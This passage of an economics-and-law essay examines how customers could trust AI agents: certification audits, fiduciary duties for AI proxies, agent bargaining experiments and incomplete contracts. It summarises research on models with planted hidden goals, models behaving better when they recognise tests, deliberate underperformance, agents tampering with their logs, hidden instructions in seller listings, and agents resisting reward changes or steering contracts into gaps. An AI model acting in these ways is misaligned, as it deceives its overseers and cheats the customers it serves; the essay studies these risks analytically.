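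Developers can also train a strong model to be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems, sometimes aiming to be right and sometimes trying to pass off a wrong answer. They trained a much smaller model to tell which solutions were correct. Over repeated rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and the solutions meant to be correct became easier for people with little time to check. The large model lost some accuracy in the process. An agent's provider would have to agree to such training, and a customer would need to know that it had taken place.

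How well these methods work depends on how much stronger the checked system is than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how models of different strengths performed in four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They rated the models on the Elo scale and estimated the overseer's success at a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91 per cent. Their estimates allowed for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The overseer succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding a flaw planted in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates were lower at larger gaps.

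The games are simple and the figures come partly from fitted curves, so the figures are a weak guide to any particular audit. The differences between the games seem more informative. An auditor facing a stronger system has reason to turn his question into a debate if he can, and to use the strongest verifier he trusts rather than rely on his own reading of the code.

### Searching for planted goals

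A regulator can check a pollution auditor's work by repeating the reading, but no instrument gives a correct reading of a model's goals. A researcher can instead test a model's auditor by secretly planting a goal in the model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, who suggested secretly changing something and paying the monitor according to whether he reports the change.

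Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a blind audit at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the software that grades models in training, even when users would not want it. One supposed quirk of that software was that it gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams knew that something might be wrong with the model but not what. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data identified the goal. The fourth team failed to identify it because they could only talk to the model, as a customer can.

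That result supports the demand for access, although four teams and one model are a small sample. Automated auditors have done worse on the same model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that an AI agent working alone found the planted goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and that combining many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) then built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models do not reveal when asked. Their auditing agent did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone did not help the agent much. How easily the agent found a behaviour depended greatly on how the researchers had planted it, which is worrying because nobody knows how closely planted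 goals resemble ones that arise by accident.

How much a certificate reduces a customer's risk depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose one agent in ten would cheat its customers, and the audit passes every honest agent. If the audit catches 75 per cent of the cheats, 2.7 per cent of certified agents are still cheats. If it catches 13 per cent, 8.8 per cent of certified agents are cheats, which is hardly better than the 10 per cent among all agents.

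### Agents that behave differently when tested

Language models can sometimes tell that they are in a test and may behave better when they can. Suppose an agent breaks its promise in 5 per cent of real deals but recognises nine tests in ten and keeps its promise in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.5 per cent. An auditor who runs 200 tests has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures, while an agent that recognised none of the tests would almost certainly fail at least one.

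An agent might also hide what it can do. In a blind audit by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Brief extra training on correct answers usually brought out a model's full ability. But it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly flag them.

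Auditors can rely less on tests by examining what a model does in actual use. According to thezvi, Apollo plans to search records of OpenAI's internal use for attempts to subvert the company's controls. It also plans to examine whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. This requires reliable records, and METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tampered with some of theirs. An auditor therefore needs logs from a system that the agent cannot write to and that is set up before the agent starts work.

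### One certificate for many customers

The café owner could not afford a $2 million audit, but split among ten million customers it would cost 20 cents each. An AI agent buying chairs would need much the same certificate, because it cannot predict another network's behaviour from the weights either. A shared audit could therefore let her establish nearly as much about an AI system as another AI system now can, even if she understands nothing about neural networks.

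Each customer would rather let the others pay the 20 cents, which is one reason the provider usually pays. That arrangement brings back the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat. A regulator could instead collect the money as a levy and assign the auditors.

When customers share an audit, its mistakes also affect all of them. If an agent could wrongly keep $10 from each of ten million customers, deceiving one auditor would be worth $100 million, and that sum grows with every new customer while the audit budget stays the same. Three audits that each miss a quarter of cheating agents would together miss fewer than 2 per cent, but only if their mistakes were independent. If all three teams ran the same tests, the second and third audits would add very little.

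### When the model changes after the audit

A certificate describes the agent on the day of the audit. Providers replace models several times a year, so an annual certificate could easily still be in force after the model has been replaced, and the new model may behave differently. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, Claude's treatment of refunds changed from one version to the next during 2026.

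Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial, and the outside audit remains annual. A stricter certificate would list the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed. The café owner's software could then use remote attestation to check whether the certificate still applied. But a provider that updated its agent every week would need 52 audits a year, which would cost $104 million at $2 million each.

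A cheaper rule would require automated reruns of the standard tests after every change, and a full audit only for new models and once a year. The automated tests would catch accidental damage. They would be much less effective against a provider that adjusted each update until it passed, so the auditor would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

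## AI representatives with a duty of loyalty

The café owner may learn from an audit that the furniture company's sales agent keeps its promises, but the audit doesn't make her any better at bargaining with that agent or spotting a clause that lets the company keep her money. She could use an AI proxy of her own, about as capable as the company's agent, to haggle over the price, read the contract and check the delivery photos for signs of forgery. A good proxy raises p in the condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ p(S + V), because it notices breaches that she would miss.

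All of this helps her only if the proxy works for her. People have long had the same worry about lawyers, trustees and estate agents, who usually know more than their clients and could profit from it. The law makes them fiduciaries, which means they must put someone else's interests ahead of their own.

### What a fiduciary owes

Suppose the café owner hires a human buyer to find her 200 chairs. Under American agency law, as Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, and Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe it, he owes her several duties:

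- He must be loyal, acting for her benefit in everything connected with the job. He may not help the furniture company against her, compete with her, or misuse confidential information, such as the $12,000 that the chairs are worth to her.
- He may not make a secret profit, such as a commission from the furniture company, even if she pays no more because of it.
- He must take as much care as buyers normally do, and more if he has special skills.
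- He must disclose what she would want to know, including his own breaches of duty. If they later disagree about whether he told her enough, he has to prove that he did.

A fiduciary who breaks these rules may have to give up what he gained, even if his client lost nothing. But giving up the gain is a weak deterrent on its own. A buyer who takes a secret $500 and has to hand it over is no worse off than if he had been honest, so he gains on average unless he is certain to be caught.

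Courts can therefore take more than the agent's secret gain. Kolt cites *Andrews v Ramsay* (1903), in which an English judge said that "a principal is entitled to have an honest agent". The agent had sold a property for a £50 fee and secretly taken £20 from the purchaser. The court made him give up both sums. With £70 to lose and £20 to gain, he could expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of discovery was at least 29 per cent.

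### What carries over to software

The rules about conduct carry over best to AI agents. A provider can train an agent to keep its user's price limit secret, and a tester can pose as a pushy seller and count how often the agent reveals it. The user can also dismiss an AI agent at any time, just as she could dismiss a human agent.

The duty of care is harder to apply, because it compares an agent with others in the same trade, and no standard has been settled yet for AI agents that buy things. Kolt points out that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Desai and Riedl report that OpenAI's Operator, which was supposed to ask before taking any significant action, bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. The agent had nothing to gain from the purchase, so a penalty for self-dealing would not have prevented it.

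Disclosure depends on what an agent knows, and Kolt describes how to determine that as an open scientific question. An agent can always produce an explanation for its choice, but Desai and Riedl warn that the explanation may not match how the system actually chose.

The remedies are the hardest part of agency law to apply to AI agents, because they require someone who can be sued and has something to lose. If an AI buyer steered the café owner toward a seller that paid commission, the money would go to the AI's provider, and the AI would have nothing to surrender. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that programming agents to care about money of their own would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. The objection also applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property. A proxy with its own bank account would have more to lose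 in court, but it would also have a reason to accept the furniture company's $500.

An AI agent may also pass work to other agents. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the client's consent or in an emergency, and remains responsible for what the subagent does. If the café owner's proxy used a price-comparison agent that earned commissions, she might never learn that the second agent existed. Kolt asks whether such a subagent should report to the human or only to the agent that appointed it. The café owner would be safer if it reported to both.

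### A legal duty or a list of harms

Kolt thinks AI agents need an overarching duty of loyalty, partly because no user can write instructions that cover every way an agent might act against her. He suggests the law could presume an agent disloyal unless it can show how its actions served the user. But he admits that turning loyalty into something software can follow is, on some level, the problem of aligning AI with human aims. He also doubts the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI, since software may not respond to pay or penalties and acts too fast for people to supervise.

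Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and would leave the solutions mostly to engineers. They think that treating software as a legal agent encourages companies to deny responsibility for it, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. They rely instead on the interfaces through which programs use one another's services, which can require a password, verify a payment or limit the number of requests. They would also add loyalty to the aims of AI training, which are now mainly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

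Desai and Riedl's main example shows why helpfulness is not enough. A user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. It finds one with every feature she wanted for $350, and she is pleased. Another shop was selling an identical one for $300, but the agent's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. They mention an AI shopping service that receives 20 per cent. At that rate, the provider would make $70 while its customer paid $50 more than necessary. In another version, nobody pays a commission, and the agent prefers the more expensive shop because its stand against animal cruelty matches values from the agent's training.

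No password or spending limit would prevent either purchase. Better training could prevent the second, but the company that trains or instructs the agent profits from the first. For that one, a legal duty on the provider, with a penalty of surrendering the commission, seems more promising. Desai and Riedl accept that companies may have to show that they have no such conflicts, so in practice they are closer to Kolt than their criticism of him suggests.

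It can even be unclear whose agent an AI is. Desai and Riedl examine the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked the platform's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant properly declines to help a customer buy a competitor's product. The customer may think of the assistant as her agent, but legally it would be the shop's.

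In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat online businesses that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when the company acts against its users. The same conflict would be stronger for an AI provider that earns its revenue from commissions than for one that charges subscriptions.

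Aguirre and colleagues (2020) argued that AI systems should be designed to put their users' interests above those of other parties, a principle Kolt cites. The Loyal Agents project, a collaboration between Stanford University and Consumer Reports, is trying to develop this idea for agents that shop and negotiate for consumers.

### Bills that would impose the duty

Legislators have so far applied the idea to chatbots more than to agents that bargain. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would bar companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests", according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*. Its specific duties of loyalty include responding to emergencies, preventing emotional dependence, and disclosing that the user is talking to a chatbot. Chatbots that deal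 substantially with health information would also need a state licence. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reported in March that the bill was still in committee.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) records another attempt, Senator Batch's motion to add a duty of loyalty for chatbots to a different bill. The idea is rare elsewhere. In June 2026, Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation, listed more than 80 entries and described only Senate Bill 624 as imposing a duty of loyalty. Most of the others protected minors from particular harms or manipulative features.

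The North Carolina wording may not help the buyer of the phonograph. Her provider could argue that a $50 difference on a purchase well within her budget was not a "significant" conflict with her interests. A law meant for bargaining agents would probably need the older and stricter rule against secret profits, which applies even if the client loses nothing.

### What happened when agents bargained

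Loyalty is of limited use if the other side has a better negotiator. *Project Deal* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of this in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

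Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because many items sold in several versions, Anthropic could compare the prices that different agents got for the same thing:

| Comparison | Result |
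|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus |
| Opus as seller instead of Haiku | $2.68 more for the same item |
| Opus as buyer instead of Haiku | $2.45 less for the same item |
| A broken folding bike | Opus sold it for $65, Haiku for $38 |
| A lab-grown ruby | Opus sold it for $65, Haiku for $35 |

The average price was about $20, so having a weaker agent cost a user roughly 12 or 13 per cent per item. Users with the weaker agent didn't notice, and on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, there would have been a 17 per cent chance of at least 17 choosing Opus.

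Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices aggressive sellers had set, so a user couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. No one bargained for themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether Haiku did better or worse than its users would have. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had found, in simulated consumer sales, that results depended heavily on which model represented each side. Some of their agents overspent their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

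These results support the demand for a proxy of comparable ability, but such a proxy may be expensive. A café owner who makes 50 such purchases a year would lose about $120 by using the weaker model, so she could justify paying up to that much more a year for the stronger one. A company that makes a thousand times as many purchases could justify paying about $120,000 more, and might get a better negotiator than she can afford.

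### How a proxy can fail its user

A proxy may serve its provider, as in the phonograph example. The conflict could be subtler if the same provider supplied both sides. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude represented every buyer and every seller. A human agent is not allowed to help the other party to a transaction, but the law is unsettled on whether two copies of a model count as one agent. Nothing suggests that the copies in Project Deal colluded. Still, a provider that earned $1 million a year from the furniture company and $240 from the café owner would have a reason to care more about the furniture company.

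A proxy may also obey the seller instead of its user, because a seller can hide instructions in the listing and messages the proxy reads, such as an order to reveal the buyer's limit. Anthropic lists this among the risks of real markets. A duty of loyalty doesn't help if the proxy mistakes the seller's words for its user's. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft built in 2025, some models were vulnerable to such manipulation. They also tended to accept the first offer, so responding quickly helped sellers 10 to 30 times more than offering better quality.

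Finally, a proxy may favour other AI systems without anyone intending it. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models choosing between products preferred descriptions written by language models more often than people did. A buyer's proxy might therefore choose a worse chair because a language model wrote its listing, and a craftsman who wrote the listing for his better chair himself would lose the sale.

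### Who binds the proxy

The café owner hired a proxy because she couldn't judge or control the company's agent, but now she has to judge and control the proxy. She could have a second AI system watch it, but Kolt notes that AI monitors are susceptible to the same risks as the agents they monitor. Relying on humans isn't a solution either, since people use such systems because they outperform humans.

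A proxy can be worth using even if she is unsure of its loyalty. Suppose she would pay $11,000 for the chairs if she bargained alone. A loyal proxy would get them for $10,000. A disloyal one would reveal that she is willing to pay up to $12,000, and she would pay $11,800. The proxy saves her money on average if the chance that it is loyal is more than about 44 per cent.

She can improve these odds by limiting the proxy's authority. If she never mentions the $12,000 and lets the proxy spend at most $11,000, even a disloyal proxy cannot make her pay more than she would have paid alone. Something other than the proxy must enforce the limit, such as her bank or software that blocks any payment not proved to be within it. The limit does not protect quality, so a disloyal proxy could still choose flimsy chairs. She may also miss a good deal at $11,500 unless the proxy can ask her to approve it.

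Desai and Riedl suggest that agents explain what they are about to do before any irreversible step. In their example, someone tells an assistant only that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant may reasonably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. If an AI agent stated such a choice before acting on it, the user could decide whether $150 is too much and set a price limit, without needing to understand how the agent works.

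She also chooses her own proxy, whereas the furniture company chooses the opposing agent. A provider that wants her to return risks losing her future business if it cheats her. But Anthropic's participants couldn't tell good representation from bad, and a provider loses no business over a disadvantage that its customers don't notice. Customers would also learn slowly from experience. If the prices of comparable goods vary by a standard deviation of $10, a customer would need about 260 purchases with each of two agents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $2.45 difference between them.

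The café owner would learn much more by sending several proxies after the same chairs, just as Anthropic found the price gaps by letting different models sell the same items. She could ask three proxies from different providers for their best offer and take the cheapest. Comparing three prices for identical chairs requires no expertise. However, all three proxies might earn commission from the same seller, and each extra proxy could leak what she is willing to pay.

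Sellers may also limit a customer's choice of agent. Desai and Riedl report that in March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site while concealing that it was an agent. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which it expects to add $10 billion in sales. If large sellers can block outside agents, a customer may have to bargain through the seller's assistant or do without one.

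A proxy from an ordinary provider leaves the café owner with a smaller problem than she started with, because she can sue the provider and it doesn't automatically gain when she overpays. She would be worse off if capable AI systems generally pursued goals of their own. Suing the provider would then not deter the proxy, and the three proxies she compared might all prefer to cooperate with the furniture company's agent. The $11,000 limit would still hold, as long as none of them could get around it.

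## Incomplete contracts with a more capable counterparty

Even a loyal proxy has to work with the contract its user signed, and every contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not specify what must happen in every situation that could arise. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) says lawyers have long known that real contracts are badly worded, ambiguous and missing important things.

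*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons for the gaps. The parties may fail to foresee an event or be unable to describe it in advance. They may foresee it but find it too costly to write down. Or they may both know that it has happened but be unable to prove it to a court. For these reasons, respectively, the café owner's contract for 200 chairs might not mention a fire rule that the city has yet to pass, the exact shade of the fabric under every kind of light, or whether the chairs are comfortable.

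When two people of similar ability sign a contract, the gaps in it surprise both of them, but a far more capable AI agent may see many of the gaps before it signs.

### Who decides in the gaps

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides when a contract doesn't cover something. Their example is a publisher that hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and then wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call this power residual control and treat ownership of a thing as the right to decide every use of it that the contract leaves open.

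Residual control affects what people do long before a gap in the contract appears. Suppose the café owner is considering handing her bookings, stock orders and staff rota to an AI agent for three years. Switching would cost her $8,000 in equipment and lost time, and the agent would bring her $12,000 after fees, for a net gain of $4,000. But a year later the city changes its rules on allergen labels, which the contract doesn't cover. Unless the provider adapts the agent, her $12,000 benefit shrinks to $2,000.

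The adaptation costs the provider almost nothing but is worth $10,000 to her. If they split that evenly, she pays $5,000 and ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had never made the move. Economists call this hold-up. If she is sure this will happen, she won't make the move, and the $4,000 gain is lost. If the chance of hold-up is q, she gains 4,000 − 5,000q on average, so the move is worthwhile if q is below 80 per cent. Against an agent that bargains well enough to get $9,000 of the $10,000, the limit falls to 44 per cent.

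The contract could instead let her order any adaptation at cost. She would then keep her $4,000, but the provider would have less reason to innovate. Suppose it could spend $2,000 developing a way to run the agent that would save it $3,000. If it needs her permission for anything the contract leaves open, she can demand half the saving. The provider would then get only $1,500 for its $2,000, so it wouldn't make the investment, and together they would miss out on a $1,000 gain. In this example she should still have control, because her control protects a larger gain than the $1,000 it destroys.

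That reasoning becomes uncomfortable as agents improve. If the agent's ideas were worth $100,000 and her investment still only $4,000, then under the theory the agent's side should have control and she should be paid in advance. The total value would be larger, but she could name a fair price only if she knew what she was giving up.

Ownership also protects the café owner only if she can replace whoever runs what she owns. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that an owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest of the firm, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. By the same logic, if she owned the booking software and the records, she could swap one AI model for another. Hart adds that buying a coal mine achieves little if only its present manager can run it, since the manager can demand a huge raise. A person who owned every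 computer an AI system ran on would be in much the same position if she could not do without that system.

### Agreeing on payoffs instead of events

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that unforeseen events need not matter. People who can foresee what they might gain or lose can write a contract about those gains and losses, and fill in the physical details later. The difficulty is getting both sides to report the gains and losses truthfully. Maskin describes a procedure for this, which would work roughly as follows for the allergen labels, assuming that the adaptation is worth $10,000 to the café owner and costs the provider $500:

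1. She announces what the adaptation is worth to her, and the provider announces what it costs. A formula turns the two figures into a price, which rises with both.
2. If she understates her figure, say at $6,000, the provider can challenge it. She pays the provider a fine and must then choose between buying the adaptation for $8,000 and going without. Someone who valued it at $6,000 would go without. She buys it, which exposes the lie.
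3. If she goes without, the challenge has failed, and the provider pays twice the fine to an outsider.
4. If the provider doesn't challenge her, she can challenge its figure in the same way.

Each side expects the other to catch a lie, so both tell the truth, and they do as well as if they had been able to describe the new rule in advance.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. As Maskin explains, their argument depends on renegotiation. Just before the provider pays the outsider, both sides would do better to cancel the payment and share the money. If the other party expects a share, she has a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. Maskin's remedy is to replace the payment with a coin toss between the two parties for a large sum. Neither gains from the toss on average, so it gives her no reward,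 but it still deters a challenger who dislikes risk. According to VoxEU, Maskin and Tirole's argument turned Hart's later research away from residual control.

Several of the argument's assumptions don't hold when a person bargains with a much more capable AI agent. She must be able to put probabilities on her possible gains and losses, which Maskin concedes may be too much to expect even of ordinary parties. Maskin and Tirole also assume that the two sides start with the same probabilities and both learn the facts afterwards. The café owner has no idea whether adapting the agent costs $500 or $5,000.

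Suppose the provider claims the work would cost it $5,000 and the customer suspects a lie. She can offer it $2,000 to do the work and nothing if it declines. If its true cost is $500, it would make $1,500 by accepting. But an agent that handles thousands of customers might decline anyway, so that she pays the double fine and other customers learn not to challenge it.

The coin toss also favours the stronger side. The risk in one contract barely affects a provider with a million of them, whereas losing $50,000 could close the café. The remedy would therefore deter the café's owner, but not the provider, from making challenges.

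### When one side thinks further ahead

Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, drops the assumption that thinking takes no time or money. In his model, a buyer and a seller start from a standard design that they know may be wrong, though they don't know how. Each can spend time or money looking for a problem before signing.

Suppose the standard booking system is wrong for one café in five. When it is, the owner loses $5,000 unless the seller adjusts it, which costs the seller $1,000. That leaves $4,000 to bargain over, and an even split gives the seller a profit of $2,000. A seller who spots the problem before signing can't charge for pointing it out, because describing the right design tells the buyer that she needs it. So the seller earns more by keeping quiet until the contract is signed.

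A buyer who knows that the standard design fails one time in five can ask for a discount. The seller expects to make 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 from later adjustments, so it can take $400 off the price. But an agent that knows the design will fail for this café gives up $400 and collects $2,000. If the agent also writes the contract, it can choose a standard design that fails half the time. If the buyer still believes the failure rate is one in five, the agent collects $1,000 on average for the same $400 discount.

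She could pay someone to look for the problem. Finding it before signing would save her the $1,000 adjustment and the seller's $2,000 profit, or $3,000 in total. An hour's review by a lawyer who charges $400 pays for itself only if the lawyer has at least a two in three chance of finding a problem that exists. The chance must be higher if she loses the discount as a result. Tirole concludes that people can spend too much on completing contracts, because part of what they save is only money that would have gone to the other side. An AI agent might do the same review for a few cents, which helps her if she has her own agent but also helps the seller.

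### Terms that nobody writes down

People sign incomplete contracts all the time and mostly come to no harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this with the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but when one is in her way, she walks around it. Law and custom supply the missing term, because if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

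Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a robot's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, as an incomplete contract. It has gaps for much the same reasons as a human contract does. Designers can't think of everything, and some of what they want is too hard to put into a formula. A robot trained only to move boxes, for example, can knock over a vase in its path. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

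They expect any robust solution to require AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and assign those actions negative value. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, would have AI systems learn what people want from statutes, court opinions and contracts. Legislators and contract drafters can't list every case either, so they use standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to a client, which carry shared expectations into situations nobody described. Nay is more interested in law as a source of these expectations than as a threat.

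Language models already do well on legal reasoning tests, so an agent may well understand that "deliver the chairs" excludes leaving them in the rain. An agent that understands this may still not care about complying. The worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example breaks the vase when she concludes that nobody will punish her. An agent with goals of its own could use its understanding of the law to find the worst conduct that a court would tolerate.

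Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system strongly strategic if it can resist changes to its reward function or manipulate the people who would make them. They suggest that people might have to offer such a system something in return for accepting a change, much as a customer pays a supplier to change a contract. The original reward function would be the starting point for that bargain, so a system that expected to bargain might hide information to strengthen its position.

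### Steering into the gap

A gap in a contract is usually a matter of luck, unless a party can influence which situation arises. Suppose the chair contract excuses the furniture company, and lets it keep the café owner's $10,000, if its courier stops operating. Couriers rarely stop operating, but the company's agent chooses the courier and may know which one is about to go bankrupt.

**Illustration with invented figures.** A contract protects the café owner in 95 per cent of the situations that would arise by chance. In the other 5 per cent she loses $10,000, so bad luck alone costs her $500 on average. Now let s be the chance that the agent can turn a covered situation into an uncovered one. Her expected loss becomes

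(0.05 + 0.95s) × $10,000

The table compares this with a more careful contract that covers 99 per cent of situations.

| Chance that steering works (s) | Expected loss, 95% covered | Expected loss, 99% covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $100 |
| 20% | $2,400 | $2,080 |
| 50% | $5,250 | $5,050 |
| 90% | $9,050 | $9,010 |

The more careful contract removes four fifths of the loss from bad luck, but only about 4 per cent of the loss from an agent that succeeds half the time. Extra clauses help mainly if they close the gaps that are easiest to reach, and the agent probably knows better than the human does which gaps those are.

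The figures are for a case in which the agent wants to steer and nobody undoes the result. A smart contract that pays out on the wrong facts has a similar weakness, but here even a judge who reads the contract sensibly may find that the clause applies.

### What courts can repair

American contract law requires each side to perform and enforce a contract in good faith. Courts can also refuse to let a party rely on an event that it wrongfully brought about. This rule best fits the bankrupt courier, but the café owner has to show that the agent chose the courier because it was failing, and the agent's records may show only that the courier was the cheapest. If courts reversed three in ten of the losses caused by steering, her expected loss at s = 50 per cent would fall from $5,250 to $3,825, before legal fees. The duty of good faith doesn't usually extend to negotiations, so it gives her little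 protection against an agent that put the gap in the contract. The duty also binds her, so she may have to defend her own decisions as fair.

When a clause has two reasonable meanings, courts may choose the one less favourable to whoever wrote it. This gives drafters a reason to be clear, but a clear term can still be bad for the other party. "All delivery dates are estimates", for example, is hard to misread but gives the buyer no firm date. A capable agent can also draft a contract that settles every doubt in its own favour, leaving a café owner to read forty pages instead of four. If her own proxy wrote an ambiguous clause, the rule works against her.

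Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a shop's contracts let it take back everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed a payment on her latest purchase. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a court could reject such terms if the customer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the shop. An AI agent that has read every such case can write contracts that narrowly pass this test. It might offer a customer three contracts, so that she has a choice, and build a modest disadvantage into each. To protect customers, courts could cancel any contract in which the AI side was much more capable, but providers would then be reluctant to offer even contracts that benefit the customer.

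### Shorter contracts and second bargains

A one-month contract leaves less time for surprises and steering than a three-year one, but it gives the provider more chances to raise the price. Suppose the café owner signs for one year at a time. By the first renewal she has spent $8,000 on the move and recovered $4,000, and she would lose the remaining $8,000 of benefits by leaving. If the provider charges half of that to renew, she gains nothing overall. Tirole adds that short contracts themselves cause gaps, because the parties have less reason to think far ahead.

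Renegotiating when a gap appears looks more promising if both sides know by then what has happened. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties have the same information at that stage and can bargain without cost. Hart acknowledges that the theory requires both to see what the contract left out. But the café owner may see only that her booking system has stopped working well and that the agent is offering to fix it for $5,000.

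The café owner can strengthen her position by making it easier to switch providers. Hart describes a power station that could avoid depending on one coal mine by building at an equal distance from several, though its transport costs would be higher. Similarly, the café owner could spend $1,000 keeping her records in a form that a rival provider can use. If switching then costs $3,000, her provider can't charge more than that for the allergen labels, and an even split of that amount would make the price $1,500. She would end up $1,500 ahead on the whole deal instead of $1,000 behind. This works only if the rival's agent is not steering her towards the same kind of gap.

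### Leaving the human in control

The contract could require the agent to stop and ask her whenever it meets a situation the contract doesn't cover. This would cause delays, and she would sometimes make bad decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get what one wants in practice. If the agent asks her to choose between two couriers and leaves out a third that is more reliable, she has the right to decide but very little real authority.

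How often an agent asks for human input might reveal something about its goals, because an agent whose goals differ from the human's loses more when the human intervenes. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that such an agent could ask only about matters on which it loses little by being overruled. It would then look cooperative while still doing as it liked on everything else.

A cheaper form of control, requiring no judgement from her, is a clause that ends the deal and refunds her money if anything happens that the contract doesn't cover. The furniture company then gains nothing by steering into a gap, and its agent has a reason to avoid gaps. She still loses the deal in the 5 per cent of cases where a gap arises by chance. Because the chairs are worth $2,000 more to her than she pays, that costs her $100 on average, compared with $5,250 when steering works half the time. The money has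 to be in escrow, and somebody has to decide whether the contract covers a situation, which the agent will dispute whenever the company stands to gain. The company also needs protection against a buyer who finds cheaper chairs and invents a gap to get out of the deal.

Automatic termination suits a single purchase much better than a service people depend on. If an AI agent runs a hospital's medicine supply, ending the contract at the first unforeseen event could hurt patients more than anything the agent was likely to demand. The hospital would have to keep another system or enough trained staff ready to take over, and pay for them even in years when nothing went wrong.

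## Binding parties stronger than the enforcer: sovereign debt and chartered companies

A clause that refunds the café owner's money works only while somebody can make the escrow holder pay. A promise not to attack cannot be enforced this way, whether an AI system or people make it, because a successful attack could leave no court to hear the claim or nobody to bring it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that parties cannot credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce their contracts.

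The problem of binding a party stronger than the enforcer also arises between countries. Some scholars of international relations, known as realists, think governments obey international law only when they wish to, because no world government enforces it. Yet governments borrow from foreigners who cannot force them to repay, and they usually repay. Legislatures have also tried to control chartered companies that had their own armies.

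### Why a government repays

When a firm fails to pay its debts, a court can sell the firm's property. But a government keeps most of its property at home, behind its own police and courts, and until the 1970s foreign courts mostly refused to hear claims against it.

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, asked how much private lenders would lend to a country they could not force to repay. A country whose income rises and falls wants to borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. In their model, developed in a companion article, lenders never again lend to a country that repudiates its debt, so the country repays as long as future loans are worth more to it than the money it owes.

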